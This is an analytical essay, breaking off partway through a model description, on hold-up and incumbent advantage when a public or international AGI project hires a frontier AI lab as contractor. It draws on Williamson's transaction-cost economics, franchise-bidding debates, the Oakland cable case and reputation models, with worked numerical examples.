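# Hold-up and incumbent advantage when a public project depends on a contractor AI lab

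## What it means to dismiss a contractor that owns the assets

Governments that want frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose systems of their day) for public purposes have few possible suppliers, because a handful of companies train such models and hold most of the chips, data and people needed. A public or joint international project could try to absorb one of these companies, or it could hire one to train and run models and keep the right to dismiss it. But the contractor may own the model weights (the numbers, learned in training, that make up a finished model), employ the researchers who know how to produce the next set, and control the data centres where the models are trained and run. Dismissing it may therefore hurt the project more than it hurts the lab.

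Economists call it hold-up when one side uses the other's dependence to extract better terms after the other has committed itself. The client, here the public or international project that hires the lab, ought to be protected by its right to end the contract. How well that right protects the client depends on how the incumbent, the lab that now holds the contract, expects the client to use it.

### Proposals that hire a lab instead of absorbing it

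Several published plans for a public AI project stop short of a takeover. Belfield (2025) gives the practical reasons in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. To nationalise the leading firms, a government would have to pay the market price, which he puts in the trillions of dollars, or expropriate them against fierce legal and political opposition. In *IV. The Project*, a 2024 essay published on Situational Awareness, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts a US government project in which the labs would have roughly the same relationship with the Defense Department as Boeing or Lockheed Martin have now. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes the United States as already on a path of "soft nationalization", in which the state gains influence over the labs without owning them. By contrast, Hastings-Woodhouse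 (2025) analyses a single project under the government's direct control in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*.

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note that the research organisation Forethought presents as work in progress, proposes the design closest to a pure client and contractor relationship. It defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. A coalition of democracies would set up an intergovernmental body, which would contract development to one or more companies (the note suggests Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind) and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. The body would own the intellectual property in its work, including the resulting models. If technically feasible, it would encrypt the weights and give each founding member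 a part, so that decrypting them would require the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches on the data centres.

That removes much from the lab's control. But the draft treaty has no clause on the training code a lab brings with it or on what its engineers know, and since the lab remains a separate company, it would presumably keep both. The project could then hold a finished model but still need the people who made it to produce a better one.

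Forethought took the idea from Intelsat, the organisation that the United States and its allies formed in 1964 to own a global system of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a private company called COMSAT managed the system in its early years and bought the satellite technology from other firms through competitive contracts. Different organisations therefore handled ownership, management and technical development, whereas a lab hired to build AGI would probably handle both management and development.

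Belfield proposes a partnership of the US government, its allies and the leading companies, modelled on the F-35 fighter programme, with one lead private contractor and many subcontractors. The partners would jointly acquire the chips and build the cluster inside the United States, and the US national security community would handle its physical, cyber and personnel security. Model developers and cloud firms would contribute their expertise and take a profit. Belfield writes that allies and companies "could always withdraw participation", so the companies, as well as the client, could threaten to end the relationship.

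These plans are close to an arrangement in which the client owns the site and the results and the contractor only operates the site, as contractors do at most of the US Department of Energy's national laboratories. At the other extreme, the contractor owns everything and sells a service. Anthropic's work on the Defense Department's classified networks was a service of this kind, divided among three firms. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic supplied the Claude model, while Palantir and Amazon Web Services operated the secure software platforms and cloud services that hosted it. A client that dismisses an operator still has the building, the chips and the weights and has to find people who can run them, whereas a client that drops a service is left with its own data and staff trained on a product they can no longer use.

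Current practice in the United States leans towards the service end. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others are putting $2.4 billion of tools and computing credits into the consortium around the Genesis Mission, a federal programme for AI in science. A computing credit is a right to use machines that still belong to somebody else.

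### Three ways to part with a contractor

Talk of "dropping" a contractor runs together three acts with different costs.

The client can end the contract early. US federal contracts commonly let the government do this for its own convenience, even if the contractor has not breached the contract, as long as the government pays for the work already done. If an AI project ends during a training run, the client has a partly trained model at best, and there may be a dispute over who keeps the checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training).

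The client can also let the contract lapse, by declining to renew it or to take up an option for further years. Because both sides know the date in advance, the client has time to prepare a successor, but the lab also has time to move its best people to other work. COMSAT lost its position in roughly this way. The 1964 agreements were interim and bound the members to negotiate permanent ones. When those took effect in 1973, management began to pass from COMSAT to Intelsat, in a transition that lasted until 1979. This is evidence that an international client can remove a private manager. But the handover took about six years, long enough for several generations of frontier AI models, even though the client owned the satellites and its members had free access to the inventions and technical data.

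The third act is recompetition, a new competition for work that an incumbent already performs. The incumbent may bid, and it loses the work only if another bidder beats it. A recompetition is therefore more a way to find out whether a replacement exists and what it would charge than a dismissal. A client can announce one without having decided to dismiss the incumbent, so the announcement is easy to make but threatens the incumbent less.

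A client can have all three of these rights under its contract and still not want to use them. Its own rules may also make them hard to use. In Forethought's draft, choosing a lab is a "major decision" that needs two thirds of the votes, and the United States would hold 52 per cent. The draft has no separate rule for ending a lab's contract, but switching to a new lab would need that two-thirds majority, so the US government could keep an incumbent in place even if every other member wanted to replace it.

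### The terms of the problem

The economics of hold-up depends on a few distinctions that people blur in ordinary speech. In the examples below, dollar figures without a cited source are invented.

A **sunk cost** is money that no later decision can recover. The money a lab spends on computing time for a training run is sunk when the run ends. The cost of the chips is only partly sunk, because the lab can rent them out or sell them. Belfield estimated in 2024 that a frontier training run cost $10–100 million, counting only the share of the hardware's cost that the run uses up, and that the cluster itself cost around ten times as much.

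A **specific asset** is worth much more in its present relationship than in its next best use. An investment can be sunk without being specific. A lab that trains a general model and sells it to thousands of firms has sunk a great deal of money into an asset that is hardly specific to any of them. If the lab then adapts a copy to a defence ministry's classified records and tests it inside the ministry's systems, that extra work is worth a lot to the ministry and close to nothing elsewhere. Clients own specific assets too, such as the software a ministry has written around one lab's model, which loses much of its value if the ministry can no longer use that model.

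The **quasi-rent** is the part of an asset's earnings that would disappear if the asset moved to its next best use. Suppose a lab fits out a data centre to the client's security standards and clears $3 billion a year from it. The lab would clear only $1.8 billion from commercial customers, who don't need the guards and shielding, so the quasi-rent is $1.2 billion a year. Hold-up can therefore run in either direction, since the client could in principle cut the lab's earnings by almost that much before the lab would prefer to leave.

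An **outside option** is what a party would get if the relationship ended. For the lab, it is mostly the commercial market. For the client, it might be another lab, a team of its own, or doing without. Rivals exist. When Axios reported a $200 million Defense Department contract for OpenAI to develop prototype frontier AI, it noted that Google and Anthropic were also working with the Pentagon. An international project's rules could change these options. Members of the body that Forethought proposes would agree to stop frontier training outside it, except with its permission. A dismissed lab would then have a much worse alternative, which helps the client. But the labs that never won the contract would also fall behind, and after a few years the client might have nobody else fit to take over. The proposal allows for hiring more than one lab, which would reduce this risk but cost more.

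The **switching cost** is everything the client loses by changing contractor, through set-up work, delay and weaker performance. A new lab's staff need security clearances. Engineers have to rebuild the client's tools around a different model, and the new model may be worse at the job for some time.

An **incomplete contract** has no rule for some future events. Every contract for frontier AI will be incomplete, since nobody can specify today which training methods a lab will use in three years or what its models will be able to do. Forethought's draft treaty has such a gap. It gives the resulting models to the project, but if a departing lab refused to hand over the training code, the parties would have to bargain over it. Much of the economic theory of ownership concerns who has the stronger bargaining position in such a dispute.

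### When a threat to dismiss is credible

A client's threat to replace a lab is credible if, once the lab has refused to yield, the client would be better off replacing it than accepting its terms.

Let *p* be the price the incumbent demands for the remaining work, *r* the price a replacement would charge for it, and *s* the client's switching cost. If the client gives in, it pays *p*. If it replaces the lab, it bears *r* + *s*. The threat is credible when

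*p* > *r* + *s*.

Suppose a rival would do the work for $4 billion and switching would cost the client another $3 billion. The incumbent can then charge up to $7 billion, because its price can exceed the rival's by as much as the switching cost before the client does better to leave. If it asks for $6 billion, the client saves $1 billion by staying, even though the rival's price is $2 billion lower. An incumbent that knows these figures can therefore ignore a threat to dismiss it at that price.

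"Price" here covers every term in dispute. A lab might ask for the right to sell the models privately, refuse some use of them, or resist a safety test that delays a release. The client has to judge what each of these is worth to it, which is far harder than comparing bids. The test for dismissal excludes what the client has already paid, because that money is sunk, but it includes later consequences. For example, a client that expects to hire many contractors may accept a loss on this one to show the others that it will do what it says.

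The inequality does not include the lab's losses. It concerns whether the threat is credible, meaning that the client would go through with dismissal, while the lab's losses determine the threat's force, meaning how much dismissal would hurt the lab. The client needs a threat that has both credibility and force. A small agency that uses a standard chatbot can change supplier in a month, so its threat is credible, but the supplier may barely notice the loss. A project that provides most of a lab's income could ruin the lab by leaving, but if no other lab can do the work, the incumbent has little reason to believe that the project will leave.

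An asset that gives the lab more to lose from dismissal can also make dismissal harder for the client to afford. The lab's secured data centre earns a large quasi-rent, so losing the contract would hurt the lab. But because the lab owns the data centre, the client would have to build or rent another, which raises the switching cost. Each investment that ties the lab more closely to the project can have both effects.

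A state has powers that an ordinary customer lacks. Hastings-Woodhouse says the Defense Production Act, a US law on industrial supply for national defence, may allow the government to compel companies to accept contracts, though the feasibility of using it this way is contested. Belfield reads the Act more narrowly, as a power to put government orders ahead of other orders. On the broader reading, the government might order an incumbent to keep working or a rival to step in, but a rival would still need months to learn the work. An international body would have no such power and would depend on the lab's home government to use it.

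People who accept all of these definitions can still disagree about whether the threat to dismiss the contractor is credible. Some think it is empty once the work has begun, because the client could choose among many suppliers before the award, but afterward the client and the contractor depend on each other. The economist Oliver Williamson named this change the fundamental transformation. Others think competition keeps the threat credible, since rivals remain in the market and the incumbent wants to keep this contract and win the next one. Still others think it depends on who owns the assets, because a client can hand the weights and the sites to a successor if it owns them, but has to start again if it owns neither.

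## The case that the threat is empty once work has begun

The view that a client loses most of its power over a contractor once work has started comes mainly from Oliver Williamson, who published an early version in *Markets and Hierarchies* (1975) and a fuller one in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). He wanted to explain why companies buy some things from suppliers and make others themselves, but his answer applies to any buyer that awards a long contract for complicated work, including a government that hires an AI lab.

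### Gaps, guile and specific assets

Williamson starts by assuming that people have bounded rationality, meaning that they try to act rationally but have limited foresight and attention. Every complex contract they write therefore has gaps. He also assumes that some people are opportunistic some of the time, and that a buyer can rarely tell in advance which ones. He defines opportunism as "self-interest-seeking with guile", which includes hiding or distorting information.

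Limited foresight or dishonesty alone would do little harm. If the parties could foresee everything, they could write a rule for every case, and a dishonest supplier would have no gap to exploit. If they couldn't foresee everything but were honest, they could sign what Williamson calls a general clause, a promise to share all relevant information and to cooperate when something unexpected happens. The trouble comes when the contract has gaps and the parties may exploit them. A lab that has promised to adapt "fairly" to a new training method can exaggerate what the change would cost, and the client may have no way to check.

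Companies do sign clauses of this sort, but they back them with firmer terms. *The Economics of Governance* (Williamson, 2005) describes a 32-year coal contract between the Nevada Power Company and the Northwest Trading Company. If an "inequitable condition" hurt one side, both had to act in good faith to correct it. The complaining side had to supply the data to prove its claim, and if the two sides did not agree within sixty days, the dispute went to arbitration.

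Even gaps and guile matter little when both sides can easily deal with somebody else. The third part of the argument is therefore the specific asset. Williamson distinguishes four kinds, and a lab working for a public project could have all of them:

- site specificity, such as a data centre built beside the client's own secure facility;
- physical specificity, such as equipment designed for the client's networks;
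- human specificity, such as engineers' knowledge of the client's records and procedures;
- dedicated assets, such as general computing capacity that the lab adds only because this client has promised to use it.

The accounting distinction between fixed and variable costs is a poor guide to which assets are specific to one project. Williamson points out that a company can often put a "fixed" asset, such as a general-purpose building, to another use, while spending on staff, which accountants treat as variable, may buy skills that are useless elsewhere. By the same reasoning, a lab's chips may be less specific to a project than its spending on staff, because the lab can rent out the chips, but no other customer will pay for the two years its staff spent learning how one ministry labels its documents.

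In a 1978 article, the economists Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian separate an asset's quasi-rent from the part of it that the other side can take. This appropriable part, in the definition that Williamson quotes, is the excess over the asset's value to "the second highest-valuing user". The secured data centre from the earlier example clears $3 billion a year from the client, of which $1.2 billion is quasi-rent. But if an allied government would pay enough for the same guards and shielding to leave the lab with $2.6 billion, the client can take at most $0.4 billion before the lab prefers the ally. A highly specialised asset can therefore be fairly safe, as long as two buyers want the same specialisation.

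### From many bidders to one

Before the award, the client may have several qualified labs to choose from, and competition among them limits the price. Williamson accepts this part of the standard account but objects that economists used to stop there, as if a competitive award guaranteed competition for the rest of the relationship.

If the winner makes no specific investment, it gets no lasting advantage. It may keep the work for twenty years, but only by continuing to match what others offer. If it does make such investments, the losing bidders can no longer compete on equal terms, because replacing the winner would destroy value. This change, called the fundamental transformation, leads to small-numbers bargaining, in which one or both sides have few or no alternative partners. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) adds that the transformation affects the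 contract's renewal as well as the years before it.

Much of the dependence grows without anyone deciding on it. A client can see specialised equipment when it pays for it, but learning by doing builds up over the contract. Staff on both sides also develop a shorthand and learn to understand each other's hints, which makes each later change easier to arrange. A client may therefore not realise how dependent it is until it prices the alternative.

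Uncertainty makes this worse when the work needs specific assets, because each surprise can lead to renegotiation with the same partner. Without such assets, frequent surprises are at most a nuisance, since either party can go elsewhere. Frontier AI seems close to the worst case because methods and capabilities change so often within the life of an ordinary government contract.

There is a good deal of evidence that businesses take the danger of hold-up seriously. According to Williamson, researchers had run more than 800 empirical tests of his approach, transaction cost economics, by 2006, and the results broadly supported it. One of the best known is Paul Joskow's study of 277 coal contracts between mines and electric utilities in force in 1979, which Crocker and Masten (1996) review in *Regulation and Administered Contracts Revisited*. Specific investment affected how long the contracts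 ran, as one would expect if the parties wanted to avoid bargaining again after making those investments. This evidence shows how companies protect themselves against hold-up, but not how often a buyer that threatens to leave is bluffing.

### The price at which the client would leave

Suppose a year's work is worth 100 to the client. Before the award, lab A can do it for 60 and lab B can do it for 62. A can charge at most 62, because B could undercut any higher price, so A can make a profit of at most 2.

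Two years later A's avoidable cost, the amount it would save by stopping work, is 55. B could still do the year's work for 62, but the client would also have to bear 15 in set-up costs and 20 in losses from delay. Switching therefore costs the client

62 + 15 + 20 = 97,

and the client gains by switching only if A asks for more than that.

| Price A asks | Client's gain if it stays with A | Client's gain if it switches to B |
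|---|---|---|
| 62 | 38 | 3 |
| 76 | 24 | 3 |
| 97 | 3 | 3 |
| 99 | 1 | 3 |

A will not work for less than 55 and the client will not pay more than 97, so they have 42 units to divide, and competition no longer determines the split. If they split the gain equally, each gets 21 and the price is 76. That price is 14 higher than at the award, even though A's cost has since fallen by 5.

The equal split and the immediate switch to B if talks fail are both assumptions. Suppose instead that both sides expect work to stop while they negotiate, so that the client gets none of the 100 and A saves its 55. They then have 45 to divide, and an equal split gives a price of 77.5. B has no influence on this price, because neither side expects the client to switch to B at 77.5.

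The threat to dismiss A works against demands above 97, so it is not completely empty, but it fails against lower demands. B is worth something to the client even if the client never hires it, since without B the client might have to pay up to 100. But B lowers that ceiling by only 3, whereas before the award it kept the price to 62.

The threshold depends on both the switching cost and how much work remains. With three years left and B bound to a price of 62 a year for all three, the client could spread the switching cost of 35 over the whole period, and the threshold would fall to about 74 a year. This works only if B is bound. If B can renegotiate its price after the first year, it will by then be the incumbent, protected by its own trained staff and its own switching cost.

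The client may get its money back at the start through lower bids. If A expects to earn 21 above its cost in the third year, it can afford to bid up to 21 less for the first two, and rivals with similar expectations will push it to do so. Williamson concedes that bidders who foresee such advantages will reflect them in their first offers, but he regards this practice, known as buying in, as risky and thinks it makes prices track costs less closely over the life of the contract. A low opening price also doesn't improve the client's bargaining position in year three, because money already saved can't be used as a threat.

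### Why a second auction does not repeat the first

The obvious remedy is to repeat the auction every few years. Williamson's best-known attack on that idea comes from a debate about utilities. In a 1968 article, *Why Regulate Utilities?*, the economist Harold Demsetz argued that an industry with room for only one supplier could still have many bidders for the right to be that supplier. He suggested that if the state gave the franchise to whoever offered the lowest price per unit, it might not need to regulate the industry. His example was a contract to make car licence plates, which he simplified by leaving out "irrelevant complications" such as long-lived equipment and uncertainty. In 1972 the legal scholar Richard Posner recommended the method for cable television.

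Williamson replied to both in *Franchise Bidding for Natural Monopolies* (1976), which he later developed into a chapter of his 1985 book. He argued that the complications Demsetz had put aside were the core of the problem. A licence-plate maker that loses the contract can stamp something else with the same presses, but a cable company can't dig up its cables and use them in another town.

The difficulties begin with awarding the contract. A low bid means little until someone has defined what the supplier will provide. When bids differ in quality as well as price, the lowest is not necessarily the best, and any rule that reduces the choice to one number will be partly arbitrary. Posner proposed letting applicants canvass residents for commitments and giving the franchise to the one with the largest guaranteed receipts. Williamson doubted that residents could judge packages of price and quality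 in the abstract. The problem would be worse for an AI project, which would have to compare models that do not exist yet, from labs with different safety practices.

Once work is under way, a fixed price soon stops matching costs if technology changes. If the agency pays the supplier's costs instead, it needs auditors, and the supplier has less reason to economise. A written quality standard needs inspectors to enforce it. The supplier can also use its accounts tactically, even threatening bankruptcy, when it knows that the agency does not want it to fail. Williamson adds that where renegotiation is common, politically skilled firms have an advantage over firms that are merely good at the work.

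Williamson gives several reasons to expect an agency in this position to look for a compromise, even though it could dismiss the supplier. Dismissal may lead to a lawsuit, the changeover is costly, and the officials who chose the supplier would look as if they had chosen badly. He quotes the political scientist Harry Eckstein, who wrote in 1956 that public decision-makers develop "a justificatory rather than a critical attitude" to their own decisions. The threshold of 97 in the example above assumed a client that compares costs and acts on the result. If the responsible officials would privately give up another 10 to avoid an embarrassing public failure, the threat starts to work only at 107. That is more than the whole year's work is worth, so they might cancel the project before they replaced the lab.

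Williamson accepts that short contracts let the client deal with events as they happen instead of trying to foresee them all, and that a supplier facing a new competition soon has a reason to treat the client fairly. But short contracts avoid these problems only if the incumbent and challengers compete for renewal on equal terms, a condition called bidding parity. He thinks parity will usually fail where the work needs specialised, long-lived assets.

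If every challenger has to build its own equipment, the incumbent starts with an enormous advantage, so Posner proposed that the successor should have the option to buy the incumbent's equipment at its original cost less depreciation. Williamson objects to nearly every part of this formula. The incumbent may have inflated the original cost by overpaying an affiliate or recording ordinary wages as capital spending. Depreciation is notoriously hard to define when equipment becomes obsolete. Because the successor doesn't have to buy, the formula also sets only a maximum price. Suppose a lab's specialised site has a depreciated cost of $6 billion and would fetch $1 billion in any other use. The successor has no reason to open at $6 billion and the incumbent has no reason to accept $1 billion, so they can argue over the $5 billion difference while the project waits.

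The City of Los Angeles tried to settle such disputes in advance. Its franchise ordinance, which Williamson reprints at length, let the city buy a utility's property at "fair value", meaning actual cost less depreciation, with no payment for goodwill or earning power. Three arbitrators had three months to decide the figure. Clauses like this narrow the dispute, but someone still has to establish the actual cost.

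Staff knowledge is harder to transfer. Williamson says experienced workers differ from equally able newcomers in four ways: they know the quirks of the particular equipment, they have found economical ways of running it, they have adjusted to one another as a team, and they share channels and codes of communication. He notes that Demsetz and Posner do not mention this problem. The problem would disappear if the incumbent's employees were willing to work for a challenger on their current terms. It is uncertain whether a lab's researchers would do so, and a challenger has to price its bid before it finds out.

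Finally, incumbents can try to change the rules. Williamson reports that cable companies sought protection from competition as their renewal dates approached, and that the US Senate passed a bill that would have given the initial franchisee "substantial preference". A large AI contractor that a public project depends on would have at least as much reason to lobby.

Each safeguard the client adds, such as an auditor, inspector or arbitrator, makes the arrangement look more like the regulation that the auction was supposed to replace. The economist Victor Goldberg independently reached a similar conclusion in 1976. Crocker and Masten quote him as saying that the problems are "intrinsic to the service, not to the act of regulation itself". For a public AI project, this would mean that the right to dismiss the lab cannot replace staff who supervise it from day to day.

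### Oakland's cable franchise

Williamson tested the argument on the city of Oakland, California. Crocker and Masten summarise what happened.

In 1970 Oakland invited companies to bid for the right to install and run a cable television system. The company offering the lowest monthly fee for basic service would win. This was close to Demsetz's recommendation of a single supplier chosen by competition on price. The fifteen-year contract set damages for failures and allowed the city to terminate if the company missed its construction deadlines.

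The competition covered only part of what the city was buying. The city and the winner would agree later on the price of the second tier of services, beyond the basic package, and on annual changes to the basic fee. A company could therefore bid low on the item that decided the award and hope to get better terms on the others, which it would negotiate without a rival. Crocker and Masten describe the bidding as misleading and possibly deceptive, and the award as defective.

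Williamson notes that a company with the economic qualifications merged with one that had the political qualifications, which bears out his remark about political skill. He thought such a merger could well be socially useful. The merger also left the city with one fewer independent company to turn to.

During the work, the city and the company quarrelled about price, quality and timing. The city had reserved the power to acquire the company's assets in such a situation and pass them to another operator, but it proved unable or unwilling to do so. Its remaining options were to impose the kind of regulatory controls that the auction was meant to avoid, or to put up with a monopolist.

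Oakland's experience suggests that a good termination clause may not solve the problem, because the city had one. It also had a claim on the assets, which many clients of AI labs would lack. The case shows that the failures Williamson predicted can occur together in one contract, but not how common they are. It involved one city and a young technology, and Williamson himself accepted that it might not be typical. Later studies of cable renewals gave a more favorable picture.

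### Demands that are not about money

The same threshold applies to demands that don't change the fee. Suppose A keeps its price at 62 but says it will no longer let the client's inspectors examine models before release. If the client values that access at 30, A's demand is equivalent to a price of 92. This is still below 97, so the client does better to give up the inspections than to dismiss the lab. At a price of 62, A can extract any concession worth less than 35 to the client.

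Looser oversight is one such concession, and slower disclosure is another. A contract might require the lab to report dangerous capabilities "promptly", and a lab that used to phone the same afternoon could start sending a report after six weeks of legal review. A lab might also press for control over use, such as a veto on certain applications. The lab doesn't have to break the contract openly in any of these cases. Williamson says the main danger to long relationships is a party "defecting from the spirit of cooperation and reverting to the letter", and a vague word such as "promptly" gives a lab plenty of room to do that.

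Hold-up in this sense can occur whether a lab refuses a use of its model because it wants more money or because its staff believe the use is wrong. The economic question is whether the lab is using the client's dependence to obtain terms that it could not have obtained before the award. If the lab stated the restriction in its bid and the client hired it anyway, the client has no grounds for complaint. But if the lab adds the restriction after two years of joint work, it may be imposing a term that the client would have rejected when it still had five labs to choose from.

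Concessions of this kind are probably easier to extract than money because they are harder to detect. Williamson notes that ordinary consumers lack the information to judge the quality of cable service, so a specialised agency has to test it, and the cost of testing is itself an argument for tolerating lapses. A legislature can see a price rise in the budget and object to it, but there may be no record that a safety test took four days instead of twenty. The official who would have to dismiss the lab over the shorter test can expect that doing so would delay the project for a benefit few people would notice.

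Personal relationships can limit hold-up. Williamson observes that people who deal with each other across a contract often come to trust one another, and that some will refuse to take part when their own organisation tries to exploit the letter of an agreement. He expects relationships with this kind of trust to survive more strain. An AI researcher who has promised a government counterpart to pass on bad news quickly might well insist on doing so. But the client can't write such people into the contract, and they may leave.

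### The client can do it too

The client can also hold up the lab, as with the secured data centre. Suppose that before starting work lab A had spent 12 on a secure site with no other use, and planned to recover the money at 4 a year over three years. Its yearly cost is then 59, of which it can avoid only 55 by stopping. After the site is finished, the client announces that it will pay 56. A loses 3 a year overall by staying but would lose 4 a year by walking out, so it stays. In the earlier example, too, both sides could accept any price from 55 to 97, and a government with power over export licences and future contracts might not settle near the middle.

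In Britain, contractors who made "excessive profits" from the state sometimes had to hand them back, according to the legal historian Patrick Atiyah, whom Williamson quotes. Crocker and Masten recount a 1932 warning by the economist A. C. Pigou that companies would hold back investment if they expected the state to abuse its power to revise contract terms.

Both sides lose when they bargain this way. Each has a long-term interest in adapting the work sensibly, but a short-term interest in taking most of the gain. Williamson expects them to waste effort haggling, and sometimes to keep quiet about an improvement because raising it would start another argument. A lab that finds a cheaper way to train the next model may not mention it if it expects the client to cut the fee.

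Fear of the client also explains why a lab would resist a contract that made the lab easy to dismiss. Williamson remarks that if an agency could cancel a franchise for any slight failure, the contract's long term would be meaningless and the supplier would have no reason to install durable equipment. In the nineteenth century, American cities typically gave gas, water and streetcar companies franchises of twenty or thirty years, and sometimes fifty. The legal scholar George Priest, whose history Crocker and Masten review, held that companies would not have made the necessary investments under shorter terms. The long franchises protected the companies but tied the cities for decades to suppliers they might have wanted to replace.

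A contractor demands more protection when it trusts the client's institutions less. Crocker and Masten also describe Brian Levy and Pablo Spiller's comparison of telecommunications in several countries. Where the state relied on regulators, private companies kept investing only if the law restrained the regulators, the government was restrained from changing that law, and institutions could enforce both restraints. Countries without these safeguards did better to offer companies licences, which were less flexible but harder to revise. An intergovernmental AI project signing its first contract would have no record of honouring contracts, so a lab asked to build a specialised site for it would have good reason to demand a long contract and heavy compensation for early dismissal, both of which would raise the project's cost of leaving.

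## The case that competition still disciplines the incumbent

A market with only one firm can still be competitive if other firms could take its place. Economists who rely on this point accept that an incumbent gains advantages as the work goes on, but they think it will use them sparingly, because a rival could bid for the contract or because it has future business to protect.

### Competition for the contract

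The idea long predates the economics of hold-up. In 1859 the English reformer Edwin Chadwick proposed that companies compete for the right to provide a city's entire water or sewage service. Crocker and Masten quote his guess that efficient bidders would offer to remove a house's sewage for two pence a week. Chadwick called this competition "for the field". A World Bank note on infrastructure contrasts it with competition "within the field", in which several firms serve customers at the same time.

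Harold Demsetz's 1968 case for franchise auctions, which Williamson attacked, rests on the same idea. Crocker and Masten see his crucial insight as the point that technology determines only how many firms do the work. The choice between regulation and a contract is a separate one that depends on how well each works in practice. By the same reasoning, several labs could still compete for a public AI project that can afford only one training run at a time.

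Posner's *Cable Television* (1970), written two years before he recommended such auctions for cable television, urged a period of experiments with different kinds of franchise, partly because nobody yet knew how serious the monopoly problem would be. In *The Appropriate Scope of Regulation in the Cable Television Industry* (1972), he concluded that only limited regulation was justified. He was less certain what the auctions would cost. Crocker and Masten quote him admitting that a contractual solution "could turn out to be quite costly" and that nobody had studied whether it would.

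Like Demsetz, Posner would have had the next winner buy the incumbent's equipment. Neeman and Orosel's *Contestable Licensing* (2004) explains how such a payment can put the bidders on equal terms. Suppose the remaining work will bring any competent lab 100 in operating profit but requires a secure site that costs 40 to build. A challenger that has to build its own site can offer at most 60 for the contract. The incumbent already has a site, so it can offer up to 100.

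Now suppose that a winning challenger must take over the incumbent's site and pay 40 for it. The challenger can still offer only 60. But the incumbent will receive 40 if it loses, so keeping the contract is worth only 60 more to it than losing, and it won't offer more than 60 either.

The valuation doesn't have to be exact for this to work. If an assessor values the site at 50, both sides' best offers fall to 50, because the incumbent receives whatever the challenger pays. The harm from a bad valuation comes earlier, because a lab that expects to be paid too little for its site will build a cheaper one. Neeman and Orosel think investment won't suffer if firms are indifferent to risk and expect the assessor's errors to average out.

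This partly answers Williamson's objection about bidding parity. Much of the haggling he predicted came from the successor's freedom to refuse the equipment, and a compulsory transfer removes that freedom. But a transfer price is useful only for things that one company can hand to another. A lab can sell its site to a challenger but not its researchers, who may not want to go. Neeman and Orosel accept that sunk costs or specific assets may sometimes cause problems too severe for their approach to be applied.

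### The value of future business

An incumbent may have reason to behave well even when no rival could take over. It may want the client's next contract, and it may have other clients who will hear how it treated this one. Economists call this a concern for reputation. Benjamin Klein used it in a 1996 article to explain both why hold-up is often absent and why it sometimes happens.

A contract is in what Benjamin Klein calls its self-enforcing range as long as each side would lose more from ending the relationship than it could gain by exploiting the other once. Peter Klein (2009), in *That Great Klein (1996) Paper*, contrasts this with Williamson's account, which attributes gaps in contracts to limited foresight. In Benjamin Klein's account, even farsighted parties leave gaps on purpose, because filling another one would cost more than it was worth. They rely on the prospect of future business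 to keep each other honest where the contract has no rule, and they accept some risk that it will not be enough.

Let *G* be the lab's one-time gain from hold-up, *v* the yearly profit it would lose afterward, and *r* its discount rate, the yearly rate at which it marks down money that it will receive later. If the business would otherwise continue indefinitely, the lab does better to hold back when

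*G* < *v*/*r*.

Lab A, from the earlier example, has an avoidable cost of 55 a year and charges 62, so it earns 7 a year. Replacing it immediately with lab B would cost the client 97 for the year's work, so A could raise its price by as much as 35 for one year. Suppose it does, and the client pays but spends the year preparing B and then drops A for good. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the profit A loses is worth 7/0.10 = 70, twice its gain. A does better to keep its price at 62, even though the client has no cheaper alternative that year.

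The prospect of losing the later years restrains A, because by then the client will have had time to prepare. An orderly handover avoids most of the delay, and the client can spread the set-up cost over a longer period. Counting only the cost of immediate dismissal would overstate A's limit, putting it at 97.

The condition can easily fail, however.

| Circumstances | A's gain from hold-up | Value of the business A loses | Does A hold back? |
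|---|---|---|---|
| Business continues indefinitely, discount rate 10% | 35 | 70 | Yes |
| Same, but discount rate 25% | 35 | 28 | No |
| Only five more years of business, discount rate 10% | 35 | about 27 | No |
| A 10% chance each year that the project ends, discount rate 10% | 35 | about 32 | No |
| Final contract | 35 | 0 | No |
| Delay now costs the client 60 instead of 20, discount rate 10% | 75 | 70 | No |

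The last row assumes that the work has become much more valuable to the client, so the client would pay more to avoid a delay. A's future profit might grow as well, and if it grew enough, A would hold back again. A would also have more to lose if it earned another 10 a year from allied governments that would leave on hearing what it had done. Even at a discount rate of 25 per cent, it would then be risking business worth 68 to gain 35.

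A known final contract can weaken A's incentive to behave well even before the final year. If the client expects A to exploit it in that year whatever happens, good behaviour the year before doesn't make A any more attractive to keep. An uncertain end date helps, as long as the end is not too likely in any given year. Labs may also discount the future heavily because, for example, they are short of cash or fear that a competitor will soon overtake them.

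A project to build AGI is a difficult case for reputation. Once the lab has built a system that can do nearly all economically useful work, the client may not need to hire a lab again, which would make this the final contract. The lab might also value keeping control of such a system, or even of the means to make another, more than any stream of government fees. Reputation is likely to work much better in the earlier years, when everyone still expects several more generations of models.

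The lab must also earn enough profit to be afraid of losing it. Suppose fierce bidding had brought A's price down to 56. A would then earn 1 a year, worth 10 at a discount rate of 10 per cent, but could gain 41 by raising its price to 97. Neeman and Orosel cite a 1981 article in which Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler found that, when no contract can enforce quality, firms maintain it only if the price leaves them enough profit over time. This conflicts somewhat with Demsetz's proposal, in which competition is supposed to bid the profit away. A client that negotiates the lowest possible fee saves 6 a year in this example but gives the lab a reason to exploit it.

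Finally, people can react only to conduct they know about. A lab that overcharges a ministry on an unclassified contract may worry about what other ministries will hear. If it cuts corners on a classified contract, most of its other customers will never find out, and when the lab's lawyers hold up a report for six weeks, the ministry may be unable to tell whether they are being cautious or obstructive.

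### A threat that nobody has to carry out

Neeman and Orosel's model was meant for services such as cable television, rubbish collection and railways, where customers and rival firms can see that quality is poor but nobody can prove it in court. The thoroughness of a lab's safety tests might be similar. Because a regulator has trouble dismissing a firm for poor quality it cannot prove, Neeman and Orosel propose contestable licensing, under which a firm keeps its licence until another firm offers to pay more for it.

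Each period of the model runs as follows:

1. The incumbent chooses high or low quality. Low quality is more profitable for that period. The regulator and all the incumbent's rivals see the choice.
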